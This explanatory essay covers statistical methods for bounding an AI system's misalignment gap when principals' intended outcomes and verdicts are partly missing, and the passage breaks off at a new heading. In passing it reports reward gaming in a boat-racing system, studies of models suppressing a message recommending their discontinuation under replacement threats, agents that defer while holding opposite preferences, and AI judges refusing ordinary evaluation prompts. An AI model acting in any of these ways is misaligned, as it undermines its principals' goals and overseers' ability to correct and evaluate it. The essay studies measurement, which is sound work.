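# Bounds on AI misalignment when the intended outcome is only partly known

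## What the misalignment gap is and which parts of it go unobserved

An AI system can finish a task without delivering what its principal, the person or organisation it works for, wanted. Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem between human principals and their agents, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their framework to AI. The intended outcome is what the principal wanted from a task, whether or not anyone recorded it. The misalignment gap is how far, on average, the system's outcomes fall short of the intended ones.

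Many intended outcomes usually go unrecorded, so an evaluator's data are consistent with several values of the gap. Measuring the gap would be routine if every intended outcome were recorded.

### The gap as an average loss

Write $Y$ for the outcome the system produced on a task and $Y^*$ for the intended outcome. A loss function $L(Y, Y^*)$ gives the shortfall on that task: zero when the outcome meets the intent, and more the further it falls short. The gap is the average of this loss over the tasks the system faces:

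$$\Delta = E[L(Y, Y^*)]$$

Often the principal can judge only whether an outcome matches the intent. Then $L$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the gap is the share of tasks that miss, so a gap of 0.1 means one task in ten. This version is easy to work with but ignores severity, since a misspelt name and a deleted database each count as one miss.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system misaligned when it chooses its behaviour by a reward function (the numerical score it is built to maximise) that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. The gap is a cruder measure because it counts only results. It can be small for a system with a badly chosen reward, on tasks where reward and intent happen to coincide. Incompetence can also produce a large gap in a system with the right aim. The gap also leaves out everyone except the principal and assumes that each task has a single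 intended outcome, which is open to doubt.

### An invented example: 1,000 tasks

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 tasks for a company. The company, as principal, records a verdict on whether the outcome met its intent for 700 of them, and 70 of those verdicts are misses. The other 300 tasks get no verdict, but someone compares their outcomes with the written instructions. That comparison shows that 15 are misses and 120 are successes, and leaves 165 undetermined.

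| Tasks | Misses | Successes | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with a verdict | 70 | 630 | 0 |
| 300 without a verdict, checked against the instructions | 15 | 120 | 165 |

The company also uses an AI judge, a language model that labels outcomes in place of a person, on the 300 tasks without a verdict. The judge labels 60 of them as misses.

### Sampling error and failure of identification

The miss rate among judged tasks is 70 out of 700, or 10%. If we treat the 700 as a random sample of the kind of task the principal judges, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7.8% to 12.2%. If the agent completed a hundred times as many tasks in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.1 points. But 30,000 tasks would then lack a verdict, and the instructions would leave 16,500 of them open. The extra data would make the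 estimate for judged tasks more precise but provide no information about the miss rate among the rest.

If 10 of the original 165 open tasks miss the intent, the gap over all 1,000 tasks is 9.5%. If 100 of them do, the gap is 18.5%. The company would have the same records in both cases, including the 700 verdicts, the instructions and the 60 flags. The AI judge would have raised at least 35 false alarms in the first case and overlooked at least 55 misses in the second, but the company cannot tell which errors the judge made without verdicts on those tasks.

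The economist Tjalling Koopmans formally drew this distinction in 1949, as the econometrician Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Koopmans asked the reader to imagine knowing the entire probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Anything that still couldn't be worked out from that distribution is a problem of identification. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. A standard confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so the interval from 7.8% to 12.2% excludes the 18.5% world but is not evidence against it.

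A quantity is point-identified when unlimited data and the assumptions made determine a single value for it. It is partially identified when they narrow it to a set of more than one value. This set, called the identified set, contains every value consistent with both the data distribution and the assumptions. Bounds are sharp when they are the tightest that the data distribution and assumptions allow. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, warns that deriving sharp bounds can take real care even in simple problems. An outer region, which contains the identified set but may include values that the data distribution and assumptions rule out, is often easier to derive.

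### How intent goes missing

Some of the missing intent was never written down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the reasons from the study of contracts: people fail to foresee every circumstance, find it too costly to spell out the ones they do foresee, cannot describe some things unambiguously, and leave some gaps on purpose to fill later. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't state that the buyer will not pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

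A verdict given afterwards could make up for incomplete instructions, but most principals do not give one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google uses internally. The 372 developers in the sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The invented company has verdicts on a far higher share of its tasks, 70%.

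Sometimes the evaluator asks for a verdict and the judge declines to give one. The closest analogue is survey nonresponse, which is called unit nonresponse when a household never answers the survey and item nonresponse when it answers but skips a question. Both are common even in well-funded surveys. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports a response rate of 67.1% for the US Current Population Survey in July 2025, and item nonresponse above 40% on income. A reviewer who judges a batch of agent outputs but leaves the awkward ones blank is producing item nonresponse. The blanks are unlikely to be random, because the reviewer skipped those outputs for being awkward.

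Instructions may also fit several outcomes. "Book a hotel near the venue" does not single out a hotel, so the record supplies only a set of possible intended outcomes. Statisticians call such observations coarse data. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) explains that coarse data extend missing data to cases where one learns only that the true value lies in some subset of the possibilities. An ordinary missing value is the extreme case, in which the subset includes every possibility. Some outcomes can still be classified from coarse data. In the example, 15 of the 300 tasks count as misses because their outcomes fail under every reading of the instructions. For the 165 open tasks, the outcome is a success under at least one reading and a failure under at least one other.

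In other cases the record holds a proxy for intent. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded points, intending it to race. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing. Proxies used for evaluation can also mislead. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or annoyance in developers' follow-up messages. It found a signal in about 8% of turns, far more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provided, and its labels matched human labels 75% of the time on a hand-checked sample. Yet they point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one, so even perfect mood labels would not measure success. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without access to a user's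 feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem more often. When the fix depended on the feedback alone, AI judges frequently failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. This is a problem for replacing missing verdicts with an AI judge, because the errors cluster where the user knew something that the judge did not.

Finally, an outcome may be unobserved because the relevant action never happened. When an agent refunds a customer, the company never sees what would have followed a refusal. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for data that show outcomes only for the actions someone took. The company could in principle judge its 165 open tasks by reviewing them, but reviewing cannot reveal an outcome that did not occur. These outcomes do not affect the gap over the 1,000 completed tasks, but they matter when the company asks whether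 a different agent, or the same agent under different rules, would have done better.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much the absent verdicts distort the picture depends on why they are absent. The standard vocabulary goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose 1976 paper *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) identifies as the first to define the term. Let $R = 1$ when a task has a verdict, let $M = 1$ when its outcome misses the intent, and let $X$ stand for recorded facts such as the type of task and its cost. Verdicts are missing at random if

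$$P(R = 1 \mid M, X) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$$

The equation means that, given the recorded facts, whether a verdict is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Among tasks with the same recorded facts, the unjudged ones then miss the intent as often as the judged ones. If the equation fails, verdicts are missing not at random.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since the condition allows a principal to review some kinds of task much more often than others. Suppose a principal has 100 cheap tasks and 100 costly ones, and finds 9 misses in the 90 cheap tasks they judge and 15 in the 50 costly tasks they judge. Pooling the verdicts gives 24 misses in 140, about 17%. If the principal picked tasks at random within each group, the verdicts are missing at random given cost. The groups are the same size, so the correct estimate is the simple average of their miss rates, 10% and 30%,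 which is 20%. If the principal instead opened only the costly tasks that already looked suspicious, the unopened ones probably have a miss rate below 30%, and reweighting by cost can't recover it.

Feedback on chat systems is much closer to the case of the suspicious principal. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. They simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset, using scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth, and the plain average of the ratings differed from true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The size of that error reflects the response rates they built into the simulation. They also found, more generally, that few ratings per topic are not enough to identify true quality, because a whole line of combinations of true quality and response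 rates fit the same counts equally well. For example, the same counts can arise when many answers are bad and all users are equally likely to rate them, or when few answers are bad but dissatisfied users are much more likely to leave a rating.

An evaluator cannot test whether verdicts are missing at random, because that would require comparing the missing verdicts with the recorded ones. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states that whether values in a given dataset are missing at random "cannot be determined empirically". An evaluator can still argue for the assumption from knowledge of how the reviewing worked, and the argument is very strong when the principal chose the tasks to review by lottery and then judged all of them.

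### From Frisch to Manski

Researchers put bounds on quantities they could not determine exactly long before the subject had a name. Erickson's *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* credits the seminal result to Corrado Gini in 1921, and the best-known early treatment is by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. The problem was to find the slope of the line relating two variables when both are measured with error. Regressing the first variable on the second gives one slope, and regressing the second on the first implies another. Frisch's *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934) showed that the true slope lies between them. If both variables are in standardised units and their correlation is 0.5, the slope is between 0.5 and 2. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the correlation but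 does not narrow the range. The result also depends on assumptions about the errors, and Frisch noted that the slope could take any value if these fail. He used the term "fictitious determinateness" for regression coefficients that look precise when the data cannot determine them.

Other bounds followed piecemeal. In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews bounded the parameters of production functions. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a conservative analysis of surveys that assumes nothing about the people who did not respond, which is close to what an evaluator with missing verdicts needs. Their proposal did not catch on, and Manski reports that by 1977 Cochran himself thought the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. People have made the same complaint about bounds ever since.

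The modern work on such bounds began with Charles Manski. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), a discussion paper published in a journal the following year, used a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers had spoken to 106 men but could find only 64 of them six months later, and 21 of those 64 now had a home. Without any assumption about the 42 missing men, the share of the original 106 with a home was between 20% and 59%. Manski wondered why nobody had used such a simple bound before, and suggested that econometricians had a "fixation" on point identification. They had also worked mostly on wages, usually in logarithms, which have no obvious upper limit and so yield no bound on the average, whereas a yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 1. In 1990 Manski extended the approach to the effects of treatments that people did not receive, and the name "partial identification"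 came into common use in the early 2000s.

The method is now mainstream in econometrics but, by Manski's account, still at the fringe in statistics and computer science. In a May 2026 revision, Dominitz and Manski found no published machine-learning work on missing data that used weak assumptions to estimate a range instead of a point. Work on AI labels has since come close to doing this. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on language models' error rates to bound how common a labelled trait is, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an interval when there are too few human labels to check an AI judge's error rates. No published study appears to have applied the whole method to misalignment.

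### Three ways to report the gap

Evaluators with the company's 1,000 tasks could take three approaches. They could report a single estimate, adding whatever assumptions they need to get one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by modelling an AI judge's error rates to estimate how often a language model fails. They could instead report sharp upper and lower bounds, with the width of the interval reflecting what the records and the stated assumptions leave unsettled. Or they could use worst-case evaluation, which judges the agent by its least favourable result over a stated set of inputs, distributions or intents.

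## The case for a single estimate, and whether missing verdicts can be ignored

A company that runs an AI agent has to decide whether to keep it, whether last month's update improved it, and whether a rival product would do better. A single estimate of the misalignment gap helps with all three, because managers can check it against a threshold, track it over time, and compare it with another system's. Intervals are harder to use because two wide ones usually overlap, and a wide interval often contains the threshold.

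A better argument for a single estimate than convenience is that evaluators usually know something about how their data arose, and they need assumptions to use that knowledge. If the company chose tasks for review at random, an analysis that lets the unjudged tasks have any miss rate from 0 to 100% ignores that fact. Reporting the resulting range would be no more honest than reporting a single estimate. So the dispute is mostly about which assumptions an evaluator can defend, and each way of getting a single estimate needs a different one.

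### Dropping the tasks without a verdict

The simplest method is to drop the 300 tasks that have no verdict, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. It gives 70 misses in 700 tasks, or 10%.

Anyone who drops the 300 unjudged tasks and reports 10% as the gap over all 1,000 is claiming that 30 of those 300 miss the intent. The written instructions already show that 15 of them do, so the claim is that another 15 misses lie among the 165 open tasks. That would be a reasonable expectation if the tasks that got verdicts had been chosen at random. If they had been chosen at random within each type of task, the company would have to reweight by type first. If reviewers skipped tasks because of how they turned out, reweighting would not help.

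### Using the AI judge's labels

The company could also treat its AI judge's labels as correct. The judge labelled 60 of the 300 tasks as misses, which brings the total to 130 misses in 1,000 tasks, or 13%.

Large evaluations often work this way because nobody could read all the output. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 23 language models through 11 simulated workplaces, for a total of more than 600,000 runs. They had GPT-5 classify whether each run contained unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Before the main runs, they compared GPT-5's labels with their own and rewrote its instructions until errors were rare. Rare errors can still matter when the behaviour is also rare. If 1% of runs contain the behaviour and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the others,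 about half of its flags are false.

Prediction-powered inference uses human verdicts to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. The evaluator runs the judge on the judged tasks as well as the unjudged ones and computes

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{f}_{\text{unjudged}} - (\bar{f}_{\text{judged}} - \bar{M}_{\text{judged}})$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the share of tasks that the judge flags, $\bar{M}$ is the share that miss according to the principal's verdicts, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated miss rate among the unjudged tasks. The name dates from 2023, but *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to survey statistics of the 1970s.

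Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. On the 700 judged tasks it would flag, on average, 52.5 of the 70 misses and 63 of the 630 successes. Its flag rate would be 16.5%, which is 6.5 points above the true miss rate of 10%. Subtracting 6.5 points from its 20% flag rate on the unjudged tasks gives an estimated miss rate of 13.5% on those tasks and a gap of 11.05% over all 1,000.

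If a lottery decided which tasks got a verdict, this method's estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A poor judge only makes it less precise. Without the lottery, the company has to assume that the judge overcounts by the same amount on tasks the principal gave a verdict on and tasks the principal skipped.

Evaluators can relax this assumption a little. Xia and colleagues apply the correction to training, where developers increasingly use AI judges to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The human-labelled responses may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, so the researchers give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled data. In all their tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the corrected methods came close to the results of training on clean labels, although some tests used another model's labels in place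 of human ones. The company could similarly give more weight to judged tasks that resemble the unjudged ones, but this corrects only for differences it can measure.

### Correcting the judge's error rates

Another correction works from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Let $\pi$ be the true miss rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the misses and a share $1-c$ of the successes, so the share of all tasks it flags is

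$$q = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the miss rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests that misdiagnose some of the people they screen. For the 300 unjudged tasks, $q$ is 0.20. If sensitivity is exactly 0.75 and specificity exactly 0.90, the miss rate is

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.75 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.65} \approx 15.4\%$$

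That is about 46 misses. Together with the 70 known from verdicts, they put the overall gap at 11.6%.

The same judge and the same 60 flags give 13.5% by one correction and 15.4% by the other because one holds the judge's overcount fixed and the other holds its error rates fixed. The overcount equals false alarms minus overlooked misses, or $0.10(1-\pi) - 0.25\pi$. It is 6.5 points when 10% of tasks miss but only 4.6 points when 15.4% do, because the judge has more misses to overlook. So if sensitivity and specificity are the same on judged and unjudged tasks, the overcount generally differs, and the company must decide which to hold fixed. Error rates seem the more natural choice for a judge that reads one task at a time.

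However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed specificity. The miss rate among the 300 tasks falls to 8.3% if specificity is 0.85 and rises to 21.4% if it is 0.95. The company could estimate both error rates from the 700 judged tasks, or from the 135 unjudged tasks that the instructions settle. Either set may be easier to judge than the 165 open tasks, where the instructions allow more than one reading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found AI judges failing where the user knew something that the judge did not, which is a reason to expect lower accuracy on the open tasks. An evaluator who knows only a minimum accuracy can use the same formula to get a range of miss rates.

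Comparing two versions of the agent is easier than estimating the miss rate of one. If $s$ and $c$ are the same for both versions, the difference in flag rates is $s + c - 1$ times the difference in miss rates. For this judge the multiplier is 0.65, so a 6.5-point fall in the flag rate means a 10-point fall in the miss rate. The company can tell which version is better without knowing $s$ and $c$, as long as the judge beats chance and its error rates did not change. This is probably the best practical case for a single number, because a badly calibrated measure can still track progress. The comparison fails if the update made the agent better at producing output that the judge passes whether or not it is a miss.

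Järviniemi and colleagues also focus on differences. They report how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changes when they alter one feature of a simulated workplace, such as a threat to replace the AI. They do this mainly because such changes help distinguish between explanations. A high rate alone could reflect a drive for self-preservation, or just a scenario that would lead a model to do almost anything.

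### Modelling why verdicts are missing

If reviewers skip tasks for reasons connected with the outcome, the company can try to model the skipping. James Heckman developed the standard approach in the 1970s for problems such as wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. His type of selection model has one equation for whether a task gets a verdict and another for whether its outcome misses. Each equation contains recorded facts and an unrecorded part. The analyst usually assumes that the two unrecorded parts are jointly normal and lets them be correlated.

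A version without recorded facts is enough to show how this works. Let $A$ stand for everything that inclines reviewers to skip a task, and $V$ for everything that makes its outcome miss:

$$\text{verdict if } A < a, \qquad \text{miss if } V > t$$

Both are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. The company sets $a$ so that 70% of tasks get a verdict and $t$ so that 10% of judged tasks miss. It can do this for many values of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0$, skipping is unrelated to missing and the gap is 10%. With $\rho = 0.5$, reviewers tend to skip the misses, so about 34% of unjudged tasks miss and the gap is about 17%. With $\rho = -0.5$, only about 1% of unjudged tasks miss and the gap is about 7%.

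All three versions fit the 700 verdicts equally well. The company can reject the last one, because the instructions show that at least 15 of the 300 unjudged tasks, or 5%, were misses. But its records can't distinguish 0 from 0.5. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same kind of trade-off in user ratings.

To estimate $\rho$ credibly, the company needs something that affects whether a task gets a verdict but not whether it misses. The reviewers' workload might qualify. Suppose the agent gets the same mix of work every week, and reviewers judge 60% of tasks in busy weeks and 90% in quiet ones. Suppose also that 8% of judged tasks miss in busy weeks and 13% in quiet weeks. Reviewers then find misses in 4.8% of all tasks in busy weeks and 11.7% in quiet weeks. The extra 30% of tasks judged in quiet weeks account for the 6.9-point difference, so about 23% of them miss, which means that busy reviewers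 must have been skipping tasks with worse outcomes.

This is evidence about missing verdicts that the other methods don't use. It doesn't cover the last 10% of tasks, which nobody reviews even in quiet weeks, so the miss rate for those tasks comes from the assumed normal curve. When an analyst has no variable like workload, the whole estimate of $\rho$ depends on the shape of that curve, and it looks precise even though the data have almost no bearing on it.

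### Estimating an agent's aims from its choices

Economists have also started to estimate what an AI system is aiming at. This is a more ambitious kind of single estimate, since it would say whether an agent that performs well shares its principal's preferences or merely defers to them. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the probability that an agent picks option $x$ from a menu $S$ as

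$$P(x \mid S) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}$$

The agent's compliance, $\alpha$, is the probability that it chooses as the principal would, using the principal's utility $u$. Otherwise it follows its own utility $v$. The terms $u(S)$ and $v(S)$ are the totals of each utility over the whole menu. Alignment here means similarity between $u$ and $v$, so an agent can be badly aligned but highly compliant.

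Each fraction is a Luce rule, under which the chance of picking an option is proportional to its utility. The odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available under a single Luce rule, but they generally do under a mixture of two different rules, which lets an analyst separate the mixture into its component rules.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, the principal picks $x$, $y$ and $z$ with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the agent picks each of them a third of the time. When the menu contains only $x$ and $y$, the principal's probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5 and the agent's are 7/15 and 8/15. The agent's odds between $x$ and $y$ are even on the full menu but 7 to 8 on the smaller one, so it can't be following a single Luce rule. If we subtract $\alpha$ times the principal's probabilities from the agent's on both menus, only $\alpha = 1/2$ leaves a remainder with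 the same odds between $x$ and $y$ on each, 1 to 2. Doubling the remainder on the full menu gives the agent's own choice probabilities, which are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The agent therefore defers to its principal half the time and otherwise follows its own preferences, which rank the options in the opposite order.

The calculation requires both the principal's and the agent's choices, and it fails if they coincide on every menu. An analyst then cannot tell whether the agent shares the principal's preferences or has different ones but always complies. The difference could matter later, because a small drop in compliance would be harmless in the first case and possibly serious in the second.

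Suleymanov proves that, outside special cases, the agent's choices alone, among four options, are enough to recover both utilities but not to tell which is the agent's and which is the principal's. For example, the same choices fit an agent that defers to its principal three-quarters of the time and one that defers a quarter of the time. So even with unlimited data and strong modelling assumptions, compliance is only partially identified, with two possible values. The distance between $u$ and $v$ is point-identified, but only if both parties follow Luce rules and compliance is the same on every menu. Suleymanov's results are purely theoretical.

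Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted a related model to real LLMs. They gave simplified medical cases to four LLM configurations, including two settings of GPT-5, and asked each to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each LLM gives to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. An LLM might diagnose illness because it assigns illness a high probability, or because it gives a lot of weight to avoiding a missed illness even when the probability is low. To separate these explanations, they asked each LLM for the probability of illness and took the answer as its belief. Even then, the choices determine only the ratios between the weights.

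The fitted costs reproduced 61% to 82% of the models' decisions. When the researchers asked the models directly which costs they applied, the stated costs reproduced only 24% to 60%, so the estimates contain information that the models' own reports do not. But the fitted costs changed substantially when the prompt included a probability of illness, even when that probability was the model's own earlier estimate. An evaluator who treated the cost ratio from one prompt as a fixed preference would therefore mispredict the system's behaviour under another. To measure misalignment from a cost ratio, the evaluator must also know which ratio the principal wanted.

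### Refusals and failed runs

The harm that missing data do to any of these estimates depends on why the data are missing, and recent AI evaluations include examples of both extremes.

AI judges sometimes decline to answer. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 AI judges the same questions in two wordings to measure how often the verdict changed. In one task, the judge had to pick the passage that better answered a medical query about COVID-19. Of 1,000 calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this task, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 an answer that did not fit the required format. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

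The prompts were identical, so the choice of judge alone determined whether a quarter of the verdicts went missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts lost to refusals are not missing at random. They also point out that rewording a question can change whether a judge answers, so dropping refusals means selecting cases by something the experiment affects.

They checked whether dropping the unanswered items had distorted their comparison of the three judges. They recomputed the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude models had answered in both wordings, and no score moved by more than 0.008. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it cannot show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused, since the 187 exclude all of those. To allow for the refusals, they counted every affected pair first as a disagreement and then as an agreement, which put Sonnet's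 consistency between 0.486 and 0.746. They preferred this range to "a point estimate resting on an assumption nobody can check".

In other studies, the system under evaluation refuses to answer some prompts, and the evaluator discards the refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined this step in bias audits, using 720 responses from three small language models to prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what action to take on matters such as housing assistance. The usual refusal filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from one model, Llama 3.1. It had refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones in the first set, and 58 North Korean and 33 American prompts in the second.

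An audit of the remaining responses would therefore miss a large difference in treatment. Including the refusals did not help, because most of the scoring tools scored a polite refusal as harmless. With one AI judge, the rate of biased responses about North Koreans was 2.38 times the rate for Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times when they were included. The model refused more often for North Koreans, so counting refusals as harmless made them look less badly treated. One word list did register a difference, but only because it contained "can", which the software found inside "can't".

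Small details of the filter also mattered. The original filter did not recognise curly apostrophes, so it let through 20 refusals of North Korean prompts in the second set. Fixing this bug raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. The study covers one refusing model and two nationalities, so it doesn't establish how common such gaps are, but it does show that a routine cleaning step can remove what an evaluator wants to measure.

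The failed runs in *Propensity Inference* are a much more benign case. About 6% of runs never finished. Järviniemi and colleagues worried that this could bias their results, either because a particular action by the model might crash the simulated workplace or because long runs might fail more often and also contain more unsanctioned behaviour. They searched the error messages and found that over 95% of recorded errors came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the key that gives access to a model. The failures also came in bursts, in which every new run failed for a short time and then none did. The researchers concluded that most failures happened before the model had produced any output, so these failures could not have depended on its behaviour.

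That is a good argument for ignoring the missing data because it explains why the data are missing. The possible error is also small. If the recorded errors are typical, fewer than 5% of the failures, or under 0.3% of all runs, had another cause. Even if all of those runs contained the behaviour, they could shift an overall rate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. Rates for a particular model or workplace could shift more if the unexplained failures cluster there. A similar argument would not work for Sonnet's refusals, because they came after the judge had read the passages.

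### Excluding refusals or scoring them as wrong

Evaluators who want a single number usually either exclude refusals or count them as failures. Which is better depends on who refused.

When an agent refuses a task, the company knows the task was not done, which is a miss if the principal wanted it done. Suppose one agent attempts 100 tasks and misses 20, while another declines the 15 hardest and misses 5 of the other 85. If the principal wanted all 100 done, both agents missed 20. Excluding refusals gives the second agent a miss rate of 5.9%, against 20% for the first, and so rewards it for avoiding hard tasks. Scoring every refusal as a miss would penalize agents for declining dangerous or fraudulent requests, even though the principal may be glad they did. Scoring refusals correctly therefore requires a verdict on whether the principal wanted each one.

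Kashif and colleagues recommend that bias audits report both the refusal rate for each group and the rate of biased content among the answers. They would put responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer in a separate category, because the frequency of these responses differed between groups. The models gave such disclaimers in 28 of 160 answers about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

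When the judge refuses to give a verdict, the agent's outcome may still be good, so scoring the refusal as a miss would penalize the agent for the judge's decision. For the invented company, counting all 300 unjudged tasks as misses gives a gap of 37%, which is useful as a worst case but not believable as an estimate. Excluding them gives a gap of 10%, but this again assumes that the unjudged tasks resemble the judged ones.

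Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded refusals from their main scores because a judge that declines has not contradicted itself. They rejected treating refusal as a third kind of verdict because a judge that refused everything would then look perfectly consistent. They counted answers in the wrong format as disagreements, since the judge had finished its response. Combining these with refusals would have put Sonnet's format failure rate at 41.7%, when it was 22.4% among the calls it attempted.

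### When one number is enough

The company's records are compatible with all of the following estimates of the gap.

| Method | What the company has to assume | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unjudged tasks | They miss as often as judged ones | 10.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge overcounts equally on both groups | 11.05% |
| Correct the judge's error rates | Sensitivity is exactly 0.75 and specificity exactly 0.90 | 11.6% |
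| Believe the judge | Its false alarms and overlooked misses cancel out | 13.0% |
| Selection model | Skipping and missing have a correlation of 0.5 | about 17% |

A single estimate is reasonable if the company can explain why the 300 verdicts are missing and the reason is unrelated to the outcomes. A lottery is the clearest example of such a reason, and an outage before the agent started work is nearly as good. Confidence in the reviewers' diligence is much weaker support, because diligent people also put off awkward cases.

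Sometimes the decision is the same whatever the company assumes. If it would withdraw the agent only for a gap above 40%, it can safely report 10%, because even 300 misses among the unjudged tasks would bring the gap to no more than 37%. But if it would withdraw the agent at 12%, the decision depends on the choice of method, and managers who see only the final number won't know that.

In that situation, collecting more verdicts would help more than improving the model. The company could pick 60 of the 300 unjudged tasks at random and have the principal judge all of them. If about 15% of those miss the intended outcome, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for the miss rate among the 300 tasks and 1.2 points for the overall gap. The company could then use prediction-powered inference to include the AI judge's labels on the other 240 tasks without assuming anything about the judge's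 accuracy.

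## The case for reporting bounds

Each of the five estimates of the company's gap depends on an assumption about the 300 unjudged tasks. An evaluator can instead assume nothing about those tasks, work out the lowest and highest gap that the records allow, and then add assumptions one at a time to see how each changes these bounds.

### Bounds with no assumption about the missing verdicts

The average loss over all tasks is a weighted average of the loss on judged tasks and the loss on unjudged ones. With $R = 1$ for a task that has a verdict,

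$$\Delta = P(R=1)\,E[L \mid R=1] + P(R=0)\,E[L \mid R=0]$$

The records supply every term on the right except the last, the average loss on unjudged tasks. For the company, 70% of tasks have a verdict and 10% of those miss, so the gap is $0.07 + 0.3m$, where $m$ is the unknown miss rate among unjudged tasks. Since $m$ must be between 0 and 1, the gap is between 7% and 37%.

These bounds are sharp. The company would have the same verdicts if all 300 unjudged tasks had succeeded, so the verdicts can't rule out 7%. They also can't rule out 37%, because all 300 could have missed, and the same reasoning applies to the values in between. Molinari proves the general result the same way, by setting all the missing outcomes to their lowest possible value, then to their highest, and checking that both versions fit the observed distribution.

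The width of the interval is the share of missing verdicts times the range of the loss:

$$P(R=0)\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

For the company, the width of the range is 0.3 times 1, or 30 percentage points, whatever the 700 verdicts were. If the principal instead gave one to five stars and 30% of the ratings were missing, the width of the range for the average rating would be 0.3 times 4, or 1.2 stars.

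The average loss has no upper bound if the loss on a single task has no maximum. For example, if the company measures loss in dollars and a mistake could cost any amount, the unjudged tasks could make the average arbitrarily large. Some percentiles can still be bounded. With 30% of verdicts missing, Molinari's formulas put the median cost over all tasks between roughly the 29th and the 71st percentile of cost among judged tasks. If successes cost nothing, both of those percentiles are zero for the company, so its median cost is zero. But the 90th percentile has no upper bound, because the most expensive tenth of all tasks could lie entirely among the 300 without a verdict. This is a problem for anyone who worries mainly about rare disasters. A hard limit on what the agent can spend or delete would help by limiting the loss.

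When evaluators bound several quantities separately, some combinations of values within the bounds may be impossible. Suppose two-thirds of tasks have been judged, and their costs are spread evenly from $0 to $3,000. The share of all tasks costing at most $1,000 is then between 2/9 and 5/9, and the share costing at most $2,000 is between 4/9 and 7/9. Each range is sharp, but the shares can't be 5/9 and 6/9 together. That would leave only 1/9 of tasks costing between $1,000 and $2,000, and the judged tasks in that range already make up 2/9 of the total. Molinari uses the same numbers to show that a band of sharp bounds, one for each threshold, is only an outer region for the whole distribution.

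### Intent known only as a set

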